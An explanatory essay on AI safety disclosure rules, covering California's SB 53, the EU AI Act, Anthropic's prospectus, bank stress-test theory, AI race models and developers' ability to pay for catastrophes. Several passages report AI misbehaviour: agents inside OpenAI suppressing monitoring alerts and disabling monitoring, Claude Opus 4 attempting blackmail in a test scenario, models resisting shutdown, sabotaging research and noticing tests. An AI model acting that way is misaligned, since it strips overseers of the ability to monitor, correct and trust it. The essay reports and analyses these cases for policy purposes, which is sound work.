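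The most important news of the year came from outside the mandated disclosures. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). SB 53's quarterly summaries of internal risk cover such dangers, but they are confidential, so the public learned of this one only when the company published it.

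OpenAI has now committed to more openness than the law requires. On September 16 it published a framework for disclosing rogue behavior by its models, promising to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Two days later Newsom asked his experts to consider adding loss-of-control incidents to SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident and having independent organizations verify developers' frameworks and reports (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026).

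State attorneys general sought information by means other than the disclosure laws. Fifteen states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI about the July attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California used subpoenas, with disappointing results by its own account. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint as saying the state received material including "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state, but if the complaint is accurate, a legal power to demand information may produce little until a court enforces it.

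No fine under SB 53 appears to have been announced. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two much older laws. The main accusation about disclosure is that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. A state can punish false assurances of this kind without a law specific to AI.

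### What Europe can demand

The European Union has stronger powers to get information from developers. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can request information, and since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that ignores a request or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information and set a deadline. If the answer isn't enough, it can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so.

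The AI Office can ask one developer about one model and then ask again, which avoids a weakness of reports that follow a fixed list. California's law, for example, requires every developer to answer the same questions. Giving the AI Office a vague answer is also riskier, because an incomplete one may lead to a fine. The public won't see most of the results, because the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

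The AI Office depends partly on incident reports to know what to ask about. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages, and hasn't said whether it reported the Medicare breach in Australia. The institute attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about what the duty to report covers. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm an AI system causes, and a break-in during a developer's internal tests may not fit that definition. The institute wants officials to interpret the duty according to its purpose and to give developers better reasons to report voluntarily in doubtful cases.

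US and European regulators have had the same problem with definitions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares US state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026, finds broad agreement on the outlines of frontier regulation but not on its scope or key definitions.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Another way to examine a mandate is to compare Anthropic's share prospectus of October 26 with the system cards and risk reports the company had published voluntarily for years. Securities law required the prospectus to describe the company's risks to investors, so the comparison shows what the legal duty added. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic was already unusually open about risks, and because SB 53 had covered its newest system cards since January.

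The filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages, or 28%, to risk, but length is a poor measure of candor. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly include a long, wide-ranging list of risks before going public. A company gains more than it loses by adding a warning, because buyers can sue if a registration statement contains a material falsehood or leaves out something important, and courts are less sympathetic to investors who were clearly warned.

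The warnings that Anthropic gave investors can be set beside its earlier technical publications:

| Subject | Earlier publication | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Claude Opus 4 attempted it in 84% of runs of one fictional scenario (system card, May 2025) | Models could "resist shutdown" and engage in "blackmail" |
| Measuring alignment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was in a test in about 13% of transcripts from one set of automated tests (system card, September 2025) | Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and Anthropic's ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result" |
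| Sabotage from inside the company | Risk from Claude Opus 4 "very low", but not completely negligible (risk report, October 2025) | Misaligned models could undermine research, including safety research, and introduce vulnerabilities into Anthropic's systems |

The system cards give a number and describe the test behind it, so a reader can ask whether the scenario was realistic or whether the next model did better. The prospectus mostly lists things that might happen, and Hope and colleagues found that investors respond less to disclosures this general. The risk report also gives an estimate that later events could show to be too low, whereas a warning that something "could" happen is almost impossible to prove wrong.

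The blogger thezvi thinks Anthropic's prospectus is softer than what the company tells other audiences. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and he concludes that Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes the same disclosures as perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Both can be right, because Nolan compares the filing with other companies' prospectuses and thezvi compares it with Anthropic's earlier statements. Nolan also notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor would learn more from that range than from the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks".

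Some of the material is more useful in a filing than in a system card. In the filing, Anthropic warns that it could lose sight of its own operations as its models do more of its coding and research. CBS News highlights a related warning that models which help to build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate". A system card covers one model at a time, so it is poorly suited to discussing a danger that builds up over several generations of models.

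Other passages are written purely for investors. In February, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a national security risk. Anthropic warns shareholders that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide it, and that customers may delay purchases or ask for more protection in their contracts. Outsiders can learn something from these warnings about the commercial consequences of a safety policy, which Anthropic had little reason to describe in a system card.

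None of the safety warnings that CBS News and Nolan highlight contains a new test result or a previously unknown incident. The prospectus seems to have added an account of how danger could affect the business, while the evidence about the models themselves still comes from documents that Anthropic began to publish voluntarily. The prospectus may matter more for its legal status than for its contents. Customers might struggle to prove a loss if Anthropic made a false claim about its safeguards in a system card, but shareholders who relied on a false registration statement when they bought have a much easier case.

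A prospectus from OpenAI would be a better test, because outsiders have found more incidents that OpenAI hadn't disclosed. OpenAI doesn't appear to have filed one publicly, but it may have submitted a draft to the SEC confidentially. A company can keep its drafts confidential until 15 days before it begins promoting the shares to investors.

### Can the government make a company speak?

A legislature that wants more specific disclosures may run into the First Amendment, which protects companies from compelled speech as well as censorship. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court made an exception that lets the government require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. Courts apply a much stricter test to requirements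 outside this exception.

The federal appeals court for the western states has twice ruled against California over disclosure laws. A 2022 law required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court found that this probably forced companies to reveal opinions on contentious subjects, and California later agreed not to enforce those parts of the law. Another law required online businesses to assess how their services might harm children and give the assessments to the state on request. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the court found that this requirement was also probably unconstitutional, even though the assessments were confidential.

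SB 53 resembles these laws in that it makes a developer describe its own policies and summarize its own view of a disputed danger. A developer could argue that "catastrophic risk" is as controversial as "disinformation". The state could reasonably answer that both 2024 cases concerned companies' judgments about what other people write and read, while SB 53 mostly concerns whether a product can help someone attack a network or make a weapon, which is closer to crash-testing a car. The state's argument would be weaker for a rule about harmful manipulation, because manipulation partly depends on what a model says.

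One California law requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and another requires them to report the financial risks they face from climate change. Business groups challenged both. In November 2025 the same appeals court suspended the climate-risk law while it considered the case, but not the emissions law. The court gave no reasons, but the result fits the view that a duty to report a quantity is more likely to survive a legal challenge than a duty to report a judgment.

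In December 2025, the AI developer xAI sued to stop a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. It argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. The ruling is preliminary and concerns facts about data, so it doesn't settle whether a state can require developers to give an opinion about catastrophic risks.

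These cases suggest that new laws should ask developers narrow questions. A developer can give a factual answer to "How many times did an agent leave its test environment this quarter?" but not to "How likely are your models to cause a catastrophe?" Readers can also compare two companies' answers to a narrow question. However, narrow questions cover only the dangers that the law's drafters thought of.

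### A fine worth eight minutes of revenue

The maximum penalty under California's SB 53, $1 million per violation, looks very small beside the revenue of the companies it covers. According to thezvi, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $7.6 million an hour. At that rate, the company would take in enough to cover California's maximum fine in about eight minutes, and New York's $3 million maximum for a repeated violation in about 24.

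A fine this small can't outweigh the profit from a false safety claim or a skipped test unless the state proves many separate violations. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), an employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can also sue the developer. That protects people who might reveal a violation, but it doesn't raise the fine for it.

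The EU caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, so the cap lags behind the size of a fast-growing company. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion, so the Commission could fine it at most about $138 million in 2026. If the cap were based on the $35 billion that Anthropic earned in the twelve months to September, it would be just over $1 billion.

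Developers may also comply because a company publicly found to have broken its own safety framework could lose government contracts, and the finding could help people who sue it. California's older laws can also go further than SB 53. In its case against OpenAI, the state wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court agreed, the sum could be far larger than any fine in the disclosure laws. But the state would first have to show which profits came from unsafe testing, and OpenAI holds most of the records that could show this.

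## When disclosure does harm

Accurate information can do damage, whether a company discloses it voluntarily or because the law requires it. It can stop banks from insuring one another, and in AI it can help attackers or speed up competition between developers. Supporters of mandates and defenders of voluntary disclosure agree that better information is worth having, and argue about how to get it.

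### News that destroys insurance

Nobody will insure a house that everyone knows will burn down next week. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, asked how much a community should pay an outsider to tell all its members what the future holds, and answered "NONE." His answer applies when people can't change what will happen and can only agree in advance to share the losses. The blog post *social value of homo economicus* (2009) quotes the passage and objects that it defies common sense, which is fair in most situations, because a homeowner who expects a fire can move the furniture.

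Suppose two banks each owe $100 million at the end of the year. One will have assets of $130 million and the other $80 million, but nobody, including the banks, knows which is which. A bank that can't pay its debts loses another $30 million because it has to sell its loans in a hurry. If the banks agree now to split their combined $210 million, each will have $105 million and both will survive.

If a regulator examines the banks and publishes the results before they sign a binding agreement, the strong bank won't agree to give up $25 million. It keeps its $130 million, while the weak bank fails and ends up with $50 million. Together they are worth $180 million instead of $210 million. Before the examination, each bank could have expected $105 million with the agreement and $90 million without it. Publication would do no harm after both banks had signed.

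Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. It also complicates the theory of unravelling, in which good firms reveal themselves and leave the bad ones exposed. If the strong bank could prove its strength, it would, and the weak bank would lose its insurance without any action by a regulator. Goldstein and Leitner note in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (2013) that a strong firm ignores this cost to weaker ones, so a government might have reason to restrict voluntary disclosure.

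### How much of a stress test to publish

A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a severe recession. In Goldstein and Leitner's model, the regulator can forecast part of each bank's capital, but later shocks could still push the bank below the level it needs. A bank can protect itself by selling its uncertain assets for a fixed sum, and buyers will pay what they think the assets are worth on average.

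If the average bank is sound, the regulator should publish nothing, since every bank can then raise enough to be safe. In bad times it should publish just enough to get the market working. Suppose four banks have forecasts of 120, 90, 90 and 60, and each needs 100. With no disclosure, buyers pay the average of 90 for each, and no bank is protected. With full disclosure, only the bank with a forecast of 120 is protected. But if the regulator gives a "pass" to the first three, whose average is 100, and a "fail" to the last, three banks are protected. Buyers aren't deceived, because they know that a pass reflects the group's average and not each bank's forecast.

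The result changes if banks already know their own condition. A bank that knows it is worth 120 may refuse to sell for 100, so the regulator has to reveal more to get the bank a better price. Under some conditions, full disclosure is then best. AI developers are closer to this case because they know their own models well.

### Banks that depend on secrecy

Dang, Gorton and colleagues (2017) argue in *Banks as Secret Keepers* that secrecy is part of what makes a bank useful. People accept a bank deposit as money because they don't have to ask what it is worth that day. If experts could easily find out which loans would fail, they would avoid the banks that made those loans, and everyone else would have to worry about what the experts knew.

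In their model, a saver pays for a company's project but needs some of the money back before the project is finished. A saver who holds shares has to sell them to an expert buyer, who can already tell whether the project will fail and will pay very little if it will. If the saver has a bank deposit instead, the bank keeps the project's details secret. A second saver then deposits money without knowing how the project is going, and the bank can use it to pay the first one in full. The two savers share the project's risk, which they couldn't do if the second one knew the outcome.

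If the loans are risky enough to tempt experts to investigate, the bank can keep their details secret only by lending less or promising depositors less. The model also assumes that the bank can't interpret these details, so the bank isn't hiding bad news that it understands. The argument therefore doesn't justify an AI developer withholding a safety test result that it understands.

Secrecy can also let losses grow. *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) gives the example of American savings and loan associations in the 1980s. The interest they paid on deposits rose above what they earned on old fixed-rate mortgages, but their accounts still showed the mortgages at their original value. Many of the associations were insolvent before it became obvious, and earlier disclosure would arguably have made the cleanup cheaper for taxpayers.

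### The 2009 stress tests

The US stress tests of 2009 look like a strong counterexample to the case for secrecy. Regulators tested the 19 largest bank holding companies and published the results bank by bank on May 7, in the middle of a financial crisis. They projected losses of about $600 billion over two years in a severe recession, and told ten of the companies to raise a combined $75 billion or so of capital. Naming the weak banks could have started runs on them, but markets became calmer, and nine of the ten raised what they needed without new government money.

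However, the Treasury had promised capital to any of these banks that couldn't raise it privately. In the two-bank example, if the government guarantees the $20 million that the weak bank lacks, the bank's lenders have no reason to panic when they see the results, and it avoids the extra $30 million loss. The guarantee replaces the insurance that was lost when the results were published. Goldstein and Leitner think the main purpose of publishing the 2009 results was probably to convince the market that the government's guarantees were credible.

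Publishing the results did have some benefit. Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino (2014) found that investors had largely worked out which banks would need capital, but learned from the results how much. Goldstein and Sapra suggest it also helped that regulators had committed themselves publicly to what banks needed to pass and what would happen to those that didn't. These effects are hard to separate from those of the guarantee or the government's other rescue measures. Share prices had also started to recover in March, two months before the results came out.

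Europe's experience in 2010 shows that publication alone isn't enough. Regulators tested 91 banks that July and failed only seven, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but the country needed an international rescue by November, largely because of its banks. No single treasury backed Europe's banks, and the tests were too lenient to be believed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of a guarantee either.

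The Federal Reserve disclosed less when it repeated its bank stress test two years later, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Should Regulators Reveal Information About Banks?* (2014). This fits a model in *Stress Tests*, from Smith School of Business, in which regulators should withhold results for individual banks in calm times and publish them in a crisis. (New York's clearing house withheld information about individual banks during panics, but its members had jointly promised to share losses.) But if regulators publish only in a crisis, publishing reveals that there is one, so they are tempted to stay quiet. A state office that could choose when to reveal an AI danger would face the same temptation.

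These arguments for secrecy apply only weakly to AI developers, which don't take deposits or routinely cover each other's losses. More importantly, people outside the company can often act on what they learn. For example, a hospital that hears about a flaw in its software can fix it.

### Details that help attackers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for true information that can cause harm or help someone cause it. An AI developer that describes how its model broke into a network may also be giving instructions to criminals.

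Whether publication does more harm than good depends partly on how quickly people can protect themselves. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use software with a flaw that a model has discovered, and 50 of them can install the fix each day. If the developer publishes the method of attack along with the fix, and criminals need five days to copy it, 750 hospitals will still be vulnerable when the attacks start. If it publishes only a warning and the fix, criminals might need 20 days to work out the method, by which time every hospital will have installed the fix. For a similar reason, security researchers report a flaw to the software's maker before they publish it, often allowing 90 days for a fix. AI may make withholding the method less effective by helping criminals work it out faster.

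This approach is less suited to biological dangers, because nobody can give every person a fix for a new pathogen. Publishing the steps by which a model helped make one would help attackers much more than defenders. Even a general statement that the model can do this shows criminals that the attempt is worthwhile, though it may also persuade governments to prepare.

The appendices to the reporting scheme by Kolt and colleagues set out who would receive different kinds of information. Only governments would receive the locations of the data centers used for training, or lists of known flaws in a developer's software. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all be told if a model had found a new vulnerability or helped with illegal access to a network. A developer could also limit which parts of government see a report, for example by sending evidence of a biological danger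 only to the agency that deals with it.

### Racing against known rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) argues that disclosure can also be dangerous because developers take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are. In the paper's model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by being less careful. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

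A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and µ is 2. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose complete safety. A team that lowered its safety by 0.1 would raise its chance of winning by 5 percentage points. But it would also add a 10% chance of disaster in the half of cases it already wins, so it would gain nothing overall. In general, teams in this position choose a safety level of s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

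If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could win by choosing slightly less than 0.1. The rival would then have about a 90% chance of causing a disaster, but with an enmity of 1, even a small chance of success is better than losing. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.4. The rival no longer gains by competing, and the chance of a disaster is 60%. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader could be completely safe.

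The paper's formulas give these average risks of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | High enmity, capability matters more (e = 1, µ = 2) | Lower enmity, capability matters less (e = 0.5, µ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns, but companies that constantly measure their own models can't realistically remain ignorant. Comparing the last two rows is more useful. Public information raises the risk from 33% to 42% in the first case and lowers it from 78% to 67% in the second.

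The result also depends on strong assumptions: the first team to succeed wins everything, a disaster is equally bad for all the teams, the teams make their choices only once, they can't agree to slow down, and no government can stop them. In reality, developers release many models, lose money from their own accidents and can sign agreements with one another.

In a later model by The Anh Han and colleagues (2020), developers race over many rounds and copy whoever does best. Careless developers move faster but can lose everything in an accident. If accidents are likely enough, careful developers win without regulation. The case for intervention is strongest when the risk is moderate, because carelessness then benefits the developer but not society. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield (2019) argued that developers are more willing to be careful if they trust their rivals to do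 the same. Information about rivals' safety can build that trust, but Armstrong and colleagues modeled only information about capability.

Disclosure laws probably do little to speed up the AI race when they cover released models, since competitors can test those themselves. Disclosures about unreleased models could speed it up more. ARI's proposal that companies disclose how much they use AI in their own research would warn the public about a real danger, but it could also show competitors that they were falling behind, which is a good reason to send the most detailed figures to a regulator first.

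### Ways to disclose less

California's SB 53 already contains several ways to limit these harms:

| Method | Harm it reduces | How SB 53 uses it | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reporting | Competitors learn about unreleased models | Only the state gets summaries of risk from internal use | They can't tell whether the state responds to a warning |
| Conclusions without methods | Attackers learn a technique | Developers may redact their published documents | They can't repeat the test |
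| Aggregation | Developers fear blame and report less | The state's annual report on incidents is anonymized | They can't tell which developer to avoid |
| Delay | Information is dangerous until people can protect themselves | The public report comes out once a year | They may learn too late to act |

Confidential reporting can also make companies more candid. Prescott and Slivinski (2009) warned that publishing the results of routine bank examinations could make it harder for supervisors to collect information. A bank that expects the public to read its answers has reason to say less. Polinsky and Shavell's argument that a duty to publish discourages testing is also weaker if only a regulator sees the results.

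Keeping a test's methods secret protects the test as well as the public. Leitner and Williams argue in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* that banks can game a stress test if they know the regulator's model, but may avoid useful investments for fear of failing if they don't. An AI developer could react similarly to a secret test, for example by removing a model's harmless ability to discuss biology. The regulator could reduce this problem by describing the types of question in advance but not publishing the questions.

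Aggregating incident reports works poorly in a small industry. If one of ten developers is responsible for 31 of their 40 incidents, the total hides the most useful fact. Removing names may not protect the developer either. Kolt and colleagues point out that readers can sometimes identify a company from the tests it ran.

Delaying disclosure is often a better compromise, provided the delay ends. Since 2010, US law has required the Federal Reserve to name the banks that borrow from its regular emergency lending facility, but only after about two years. The public can eventually judge whether the Fed lent wisely, and banks can borrow without risking a run. SB 53, by contrast, sets no date for making individual incident reports public.

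The main drawback of all these methods is that outsiders can't check the company or its regulator. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to review a developer's redactions, so a developer could remove an embarrassing result on the pretext of "public safety". Illinois will have a partial remedy from 2028, when an independent auditor can read the unredacted text.

The public finds it harder to check a regulator when the reports it receives are confidential. Goldstein and Sapra argue that publishing stress-test results disciplines supervisors, who might otherwise conceal a bank's problems and let it keep operating. Bear Stearns's investors, for example, couldn't object to the SEC's inaction because they didn't know what its staff had seen. California could reduce this risk, without revealing anything dangerous, by publishing how many reports it received, how many it investigated and how often it asked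 a developer to change something.

### Who should know what

The public should know broadly what a released model can do, how it scored on safety tests and which safeguards it has. People should also be told about any serious incident, including the developer's name, once the victims have had a chance to protect themselves. This information lets people choose products, repair their systems and judge whether the law is working. It gives little help to attackers, and competitors can find out much of it anyway.

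Developers should give a regulator the details that would be harmful to publish, such as the progress of unreleased models, unfixed security flaws and the full results of tests for dangerous capabilities, but only if the regulator can understand them and keep them secure. If a poorly protected regulator held every developer's secrets, a breach could do more harm than any single published report.

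Some information should go to neither the public nor regulators. A regulator needs to know that a model can help make a pathogen, but it doesn't need a copy of the steps. Its experts can examine the evidence on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions. The same goes for model weights and working attack software, which should be kept in as few places as possible.

The three positions disagree mostly about who decides which category of disclosure a fact belongs in. Defenders of voluntary disclosure would leave the decision to the developer, which knows the dangers best but gains from hiding its failures. Supporters of mandates would write the categories into law and have someone other than the developer check the redactions. Under supervised self-regulation, the industry body would see almost everything and could decide how much to pass on, although its members would share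 an interest in withholding bad news. The developer's expertise is a good reason to let it propose redactions, but not to let it make the final decision.

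## Financial reserves and the ability to pay for a catastrophe

The case for secrecy is much weaker for a developer's finances, because financial figures don't help anyone carry out an attack. Outsiders need the figures because a company's promise to pay for harm is worth only as much as the company has. The threat of damages is also supposed to make companies careful, but it works less well on a company that couldn't pay them. Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper.

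### How limited assets reduce care

Suppose a developer's new model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. If the company has only $130 billion to lose, its expected liability is $130 million. It would therefore spend at most $130 million to remove the danger, although spending up to $1 billion would be worthwhile for society.

Let x be what the company spends on safety, p(x) the chance of an accident, h the harm and w the company's wealth. The socially optimal x minimizes x + p(x)h, but a company under strict liability minimizes x + p(x)w when h is greater than w.

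A $100 million safety program that halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm, but it would save the company only $65 million in expected liability, so the company wouldn't buy it. Shavell showed that a negligence rule can do better. If courts consider the program part of reasonable care, a company that buys it owes nothing after an accident and saves the full $130 million in expected liability. But the victims of a careful company get no compensation, and the court has to know what reasonable care was for a technology that may be only months old.

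The $130 billion in this example is close to Anthropic's cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, but its shareholders could lose more than that. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts the company's market value at about $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading on November 19. If a catastrophe wiped out all of that, the shareholders' expected loss would be $1.3 billion, more than the expected harm. Anthropic therefore has a stronger reason to be careful than its cash alone would give it.

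Victims couldn't rely on that value, though, because it is mostly investors' estimate of future profits, and that estimate would probably collapse just when victims needed money. It also fluctuates. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, and that some were considering $1.1 trillion a month later. A developer whose shares had already fallen by 90% would have much less to lose from a reckless release, and perhaps a lot to gain.

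### Four possible remedies

The law could require a developer to report how much it could pay for a catastrophe. Disclosure would not itself increase that amount, but it would show, for example, that a developer with $130 billion could not cover $1 trillion in damage. Customers or lenders might then insist on more protection.

Requiring the developer to hold a minimum reserve of $200 billion would increase its expected liability to $200 million. Some companies wouldn't be able to raise the minimum and would have to leave the market, including some whose products do more good than harm.

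With compulsory insurance, an insurer's money would also be available to pay for a catastrophe. Full cover for the risk in the example would cost at least $1 billion, so the developer would pay for the whole expected harm through its premium. If the insurer halved the premium for a company with the safety program, the company would spend $100 million on the program to save $500 million. Shavell pointed out that this works only if the insurer can observe how careful the company is. If the premium is the same regardless of care, an insured developer has even less reason to be careful than an uninsured one that could lose its own $130 billion.

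With a government backstop, taxpayers cover losses above a certain level. Victims get paid, but the developer has no extra reason to prevent the catastrophe unless the government charges it a fee that depends on the risk.

### Tether and FTX

Only the first of these remedies could work without a law, and cryptocurrency companies have already tried it. Tether issues the largest stablecoin, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar. For years it told customers that it held a dollar for every token. In October 2021 a US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, found that Tether's accounts had held enough money to back its tokens on only 27.6% of the days in a 26-month sample from 2016 to 2018. Tether paid a $41 million fine without admitting or denying the findings.

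New York's attorney general had found earlier that year that Tether passed an accounting firm's review of its reserves in September 2017 after an affiliated exchange moved about $382 million into its account that morning. In November 2018 Tether published a bank's letter confirming that its tokens were fully backed, and the next day it began to transfer hundreds of millions of dollars to the affiliate. Tether held the money on both occasions, but only briefly. Customers didn't abandon Tether over these findings, and its token remained the largest of its kind.

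FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion less than it owed its customers. Four days before it filed for bankruptcy, its founder Sam Bankman-Fried posted that FTX had enough to cover all client holdings. The balance sheet of FTX's trading affiliate included billions of dollars' worth of a token that FTX had created, and the token lost most of its value as FTX collapsed. FTX's website also displayed the balance of an insurance fund for absorbing trading losses. At Bankman-Fried's trial in 2023, the former technology chief Gary Wang testified that this figure was false. Software had regularly increased it by an amount calculated by multiplying trading volume by a random number.

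### What proof of reserves leaves out

After FTX failed, other exchanges tried to reassure customers with "proof of reserves". An exchange first shows that it controls certain coins by signing a message with the secret key that unlocks them. Anyone can see those coins on a public ledger. The exchange then turns each customer's balance into a hash, a short code that changes if the balance does. It combines these codes in pairs and keeps combining the results until one code represents the whole list. Each customer can check that the list includes their correct balance, and the total shows how much the exchange owes its customers.

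Such a check is good evidence of an exchange's assets but poor evidence of its debts. Suppose an exchange holds $7 billion in coins and owes its customers $10 billion. If it borrows $3 billion in coins for the day of the check, its holdings will match its customers' balances. It will then owe $13 billion in total, but the loan won't appear in the check, which counts only debts to customers.

An exchange can also leave customers off the list and hope they don't check. If 1% of customers check and the exchange omits 100 accounts, it has a 63% chance of getting caught (1 − 0.99^100). If it omits ten very large accounts instead, the chance is only about 10%. Mazars, an accounting firm that had prepared proof-of-reserves reports for Binance and others, suspended the work in December 2022.

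An AI developer would have the same problem on a larger scale, because it could easily prove that it had $10 billion in the bank but couldn't list everyone it might injure.

### The GENIUS Act

The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on July 18, 2025, replaced self-declared stablecoin reserves with a mandate. Issuers must hold at least a dollar of reserves for every dollar of tokens, in cash, short-term Treasury bills and a few similar assets. They must publish the composition of their reserves every month. An accounting firm must examine each report, and the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify it, with criminal penalties for knowingly certifying a false one. The largest issuers must also publish audited annual accounts. If an issuer fails, token holders have a claim on the reserves ahead of its other creditors.

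The Act takes effect 120 days after the main regulators issue their final rules, or on January 18, 2027, whichever comes first. As of early December 2026, compulsory reports therefore had little or no track record.

An honest report on reserves doesn't guarantee that the money will be available. Circle, which issues the second-largest stablecoin, had been voluntarily publishing accountants' reports on its reserves. In March 2023 it disclosed that $3.3 billion of its roughly $40 billion in reserves was stuck in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. The token fell below 90 cents and recovered after the US government guaranteed the bank's deposits.

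### Anthropic's cash and commitments

Securities law has produced more information about Anthropic's ability to pay for a catastrophe than any AI law has. According to the filing that thezvi quotes, Anthropic had $131.7 billion on June 30, 2026, made up of $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments.

Estimates of Anthropic's computing commitments ranged from $450 billion to more than $800 billion, mostly because they included different agreements. The Tribune's *Anthropics confidential IPO filing reveals USD 80.7 billion H1 loss* (2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account of a draft of the filing. The $450 billion covered only cloud computing agreements. A deal for Google chips through Broadcom added more than $160 billion, for a total above $600 billion.

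The public filing of October 26 left the total blank. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) added up the deals named in the filing and got $782 billion to $807 billion. That includes $125 billion to $150 billion for Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031, and about $20 billion for AMD chips. Neither purchase has a fixed price. The other named deals come to about $637 billion.

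Anthropic filled in the blank on November 2, disclosing $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in payments without a fixed amount, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The $895.4 billion is about $260 billion more than the firm part of the journalists' list, presumably because of deals that the October filing didn't describe in detail and others that Anthropic signed or enlarged later. An amendment of November 10 raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

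Anthropic would pay this over many years. Only $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 30, 2026, with about $381 billion more due by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Radar Digital adds that in the November 2 version, $213.8 billion depended on conditions such as a supplier finding financing, or came with a right to terminate.

Many of Anthropic's largest commitments are hard to cancel, however. It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts even if it doesn't use the computers, and it can generally end these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them. But it can end its deal with SpaceX's AI business on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

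### Why a cash balance isn't a reserve

Payments due within a year would use more than half of the cash Anthropic held in June if new revenue didn't cover them. Revenue might well cover them, since the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter alone. But a catastrophe could reduce revenue while also bringing claims. About 80% of sales in the first half of 2026 depended on how much customers used the models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026), and customers can cut their use very quickly. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slower growth could strain its available cash and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

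Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can meet its obligations if demand is lower than expected. This is sensible protection against weak sales, but it wasn't designed for a disaster caused by the company's own model.

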